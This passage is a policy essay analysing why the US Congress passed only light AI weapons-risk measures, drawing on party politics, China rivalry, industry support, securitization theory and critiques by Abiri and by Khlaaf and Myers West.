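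### Party fights and China

Romney's group left disinformation and bias out of its plan, and its bill barred the new office from requiring tests for anything except CBRN and cyber risks. This would have reassured Republicans who feared, as some clearly did, that federal testers would end up judging chatbots by their politics. When Cruz withdrew his compromise on the moratorium, he blamed, among others, left-wing groups that wanted to use state regulations "to mandate woke AI," according to Newser's *Big Bill's AI Regulatory Ban Was Shot Down 99-1*.

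News coverage offers some indirect evidence. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) collected 31,252 articles published between January 2022 and October 2024 by 115 outlets in six countries. It used a language model to identify articles that described effects of AI and to categorize the harmful ones. In the United States, right-leaning outlets reported most on malicious actors and misuse, while left-leaning outlets reported most on socioeconomic and environmental risks. A Republican who proposes a bill against misuse is therefore probably addressing the kind of AI risk that Republican voters hear about most. This evidence is limited because the misuse category also includes fraud, surveillance and disinformation, so it does not show how often right-leaning outlets wrote about pathogens.

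A bill that regulates speech can still win support from both parties. The Take It Down Act restricts what people may publish, and it got 409 votes in the House even though civil liberties groups warned that platforms would take down lawful images to be safe. Congress seems to divide over political speech and bias much more than over speech in general. Party disputes also came up when the subject was biological weapons. At the December 2025 hearing on AI and biology, Democrats talked about measles, health insurance and Trump's order against state AI laws.

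Rivalry with China helps to explain the biotechnology provisions in the fiscal 2026 defense act. The BIOSECURE Act restricts what companies may buy if they want federal business, a stronger measure than Congress has imposed on any AI developer over weapons risk. Romney's group may also have been appealing to this rivalry when it put "American Dominance" in the title of a bill that mostly restrained American companies. But rivalry with China is also the standard argument against such restraints, and House Speaker Mike Johnson used it in September 2026. The GAIN AI Act, which would have favored American chip buyers over Chinese ones, also failed.

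### What companies accepted and what the laws cost

The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed the June 2026 letter asking for compulsory screening of DNA orders, and several DNA companies endorsed the Cotton and Klobuchar bill. Members of Congress risk little by sponsoring a bill with this kind of industry support, and more when a rich company opposes it, as Nvidia did in its campaign against the GAIN AI Act.

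Company support has not been enough to pass legislation, however. Amodei asked for compulsory testing in 2023, and Congress still hasn't required it. The moratorium's defeat is even stronger evidence, because major technology companies including Microsoft and Meta had made it their top priority and White House technology advisers wanted it too, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025). It lost by 98 votes. Nvidia did get its way, but it wanted Congress to leave the law alone, while Microsoft and Meta needed Congress to change it.

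The light burden of the enacted duties is the explanation that fits the table best. Section 1638 states a policy, and section 1535 requires senior officers to hold meetings and write a report. H.R. 3029, which passed the House, would give work to a standards agency, and none of the three requires anyone to redesign a product. There are exceptions, however. Markey and Budd's bill for a strategy on AI and public health would also have placed a light duty on government, but it stalled in two successive Congresses. The Take It Down Act and the BIOSECURE Act passed despite imposing heavier duties.

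There are too few cases to separate these explanations. Most of the enacted weapons provisions both cost industry little and were part of a defense bill, so either fact could explain their success. The GAIN AI Act suggests that cost to industry matters more, since it was dropped from the same defense bill that carried section 1535. The BIOSECURE Act suggests that being in a defense bill matters more, since it passed in one despite hurting some companies, although most of those companies are Chinese and have little support in Congress. The involvement of familiar agencies and distance from the fights over bias probably explain why members sponsored weapons bills better than they explain why any of those bills passed.

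### Whether Congress securitized AI

In *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), the political scientists Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde argued that an issue becomes a matter of security when someone declares that it threatens the survival of something people value, such as a state or a species, and an audience accepts the claim. Danger alone is not enough, and a declaration that persuades nobody is only a "securitizing move." Once accepted, the claim justifies exceptional measures that break the rules of normal politics. In their theory, a government need not actually take such a measure, as long as enough people have accepted the threat to make one legitimate.

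They also thought a warning is more likely to succeed if the speaker has authority and the threat resembles things people already fear. Weapons risk from AI meets both conditions, since the warnings came from the people building the models and from intelligence agencies, and Americans feared anthrax and stolen warheads long before chatbots appeared.

Members of Congress and their witnesses certainly declared a threat. Amodei did so in 2023, and Blumenthal and Romney's group followed him.

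Acceptance is harder to judge, partly because the theory is vague about it. Thierry Balzacq, one of its best-known critics, argued in 2005 that it pays too little attention to who the audience is and the circumstances in which it listens. In Congress there are several audiences. The few dozen members who sponsored these bills accepted the threat, and few of their colleagues denied it in public. But a bill also needs party leaders, who control the floor, and a president who will sign it. In September 2026, Johnson and Trump dismissed the most extreme fears, those of AI wiping out humanity or taking over. They had not exactly rejected the warning about terrorists and pathogens, but they had not changed the law for developers in response to it either.

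Congress kept to ordinary measures, such as a report due in 180 days. Even the strict bills relied on tools such as fines, deadlines and appeals.

In June 2026, the executive branch put export controls on two Anthropic models, mainly because of worries about hacking rather than bioweapons. Lori Trahan complained that officials were deciding company by company who could use the newest models, with "No law. No process. No oversight," according to Tech Policy Press's review of that month (2026). In July, the White House discussed voluntary standards with AI companies and sent them a draft, but it had published nothing by the end of the month, according to Tech Policy Press's July review (2026). Tucker (2026) reported in August, in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*, that members of Congress had criticized an "ad-hoc" strategy.

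Several members responded by asking for more ordinary procedure. Hawley told Roll Call that he was glad the administration was testing models informally but wanted "a little more process around it." The FRONTIER Act would allow emergency orders but require hearings, written findings and expiry dates for them. Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde would probably have approved, because they thought governments should usually handle a problem through normal politics rather than treat it as an emergency.

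The French scholar Didier Bigo criticizes the theory on different grounds, arguing that security is mostly the daily work of professionals, who collect data, write guidance and ask for budgets, and that dramatic declarations matter less. This describes the defense acts rather well. An AI committee that meets every three months and an advisory guide from the NSA are both work of this kind. *From CRS* (2026), a blog repost of a Congressional Research Service summary, also noted that the executive branch's focus seemed to be moving from AI safety under Biden to security under Trump. But under Bigo's approach, almost anything in a defense bill would count as securitization, so the word would no longer help to tell strong cases from weak ones.

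By the 1998 definition, Congress made a securitizing move and mostly stopped there.

### Security as an argument against regulation

Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, thinks that talk of national security has mainly held AI regulation back. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win the AI race. Abiri argues that this belief depends on assuming that a lead in AI will last, that rules greatly slow developers down, and that speed does more for national security than oversight would.

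Abiri rejects all three. The measured gap between American and Chinese AI systems fell from 9 percent to 2 percent in 13 months, so a country might give up lasting protections for a lead of a few months. Clear rules can help companies by reducing uncertainty. Deregulation also removes protections, such as model testing and the screening of DNA orders, that make it harder for small groups to get biological weapons. Abiri therefore regards weapons risk as a reason to regulate, while the argument that blocks regulation is the race with China.

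Abiri concludes that linking AI leadership with national security creates "a nearly irresistible argument against meaningful regulation." Many statements by politicians and AI companies support him. When Cruz announced a 2025 hearing on winning the AI race, he said that the way to beat China was to innovate faster, not to burden developers with "European-style regulations." That year OpenAI told the White House that state AI rules might undermine national security, and Google asked for federal preemption of state laws on frontier models partly on security grounds.

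The moratorium's defeat seriously undermines that conclusion. Its supporters warned that the United States might lose the race to China without it, as Abiri notes, but 99 senators voted to strike it. Worries about children and consumer protection easily outweighed the argument about China, which shows that lawmakers can resist it. Abiri treats the proposal as the high point of this way of thinking and mentions only in passing that it failed.

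Abiri's reading of Amodei's 2023 testimony is also one-sided. He says the testimony encouraged acceleration because Amodei warned of grave threats and opposed handing power to adversaries. But Amodei also asked for compulsory tests and accepted that they might slow AI development substantially.

Other cases fit Abiri's argument better. Trump revoked Biden's AI order in 2025 on the grounds that its requirements threatened American technological leadership, which also ended the reporting rule for large models. In 2026, Johnson answered calls for AI rules by warning about China. Even the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act accepted that America was in a race. In the announcement from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, Trahan promised to protect the public without slowing "the innovation that keeps America competitive," and Erin Houchin said that innovation and guardrails were both necessary to stay ahead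 of adversaries. An effective test for weapons risk would sometimes slow a company down, and a sponsor who has promised not to slow innovation will find that hard to defend.

Members of Congress use "national security" to make two different arguments. The threat of a terrorist using a chatbot is a reason for tests and safeguards, while the threat from a rival government may be a reason to develop AI quickly. Members can sincerely believe both. When the two arguments have conflicted over rules for AI developers, the president and the House leadership have usually backed the argument for speed.

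Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, which is critical of the large technology companies, argue in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) that talk of an arms race and of "existential" risk has let AI companies decide how much danger everyone else should accept. They contrast this with nuclear power, where Chauncey Starr, an engineer who had worked on the Manhattan Project, proposed capping the risk from nuclear plants at about 100 deaths a year per million people. Starr thought that experts should estimate a risk and that a democratic society should decide how much of it to tolerate.

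Khlaaf and Myers West write mainly about military AI, but the bills on commercial models have the same gap. The FRONTIER Act specifies how much harm counts as a catastrophe but does not limit how likely one may be. The company chooses the thresholds in its own plan and can argue that the benefits outweigh the risk. Romney's bill also set no numerical limit and would have let an official decide whether safeguards were sufficient.

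A numerical limit on acceptable risk would be difficult to set. Engineers can estimate how often a valve will fail from past failures, but there is no comparable record for attacks with AI-assisted weapons. Someone still has to decide how much risk is acceptable, and unless Congress passes a law, it will mostly be the AI companies.
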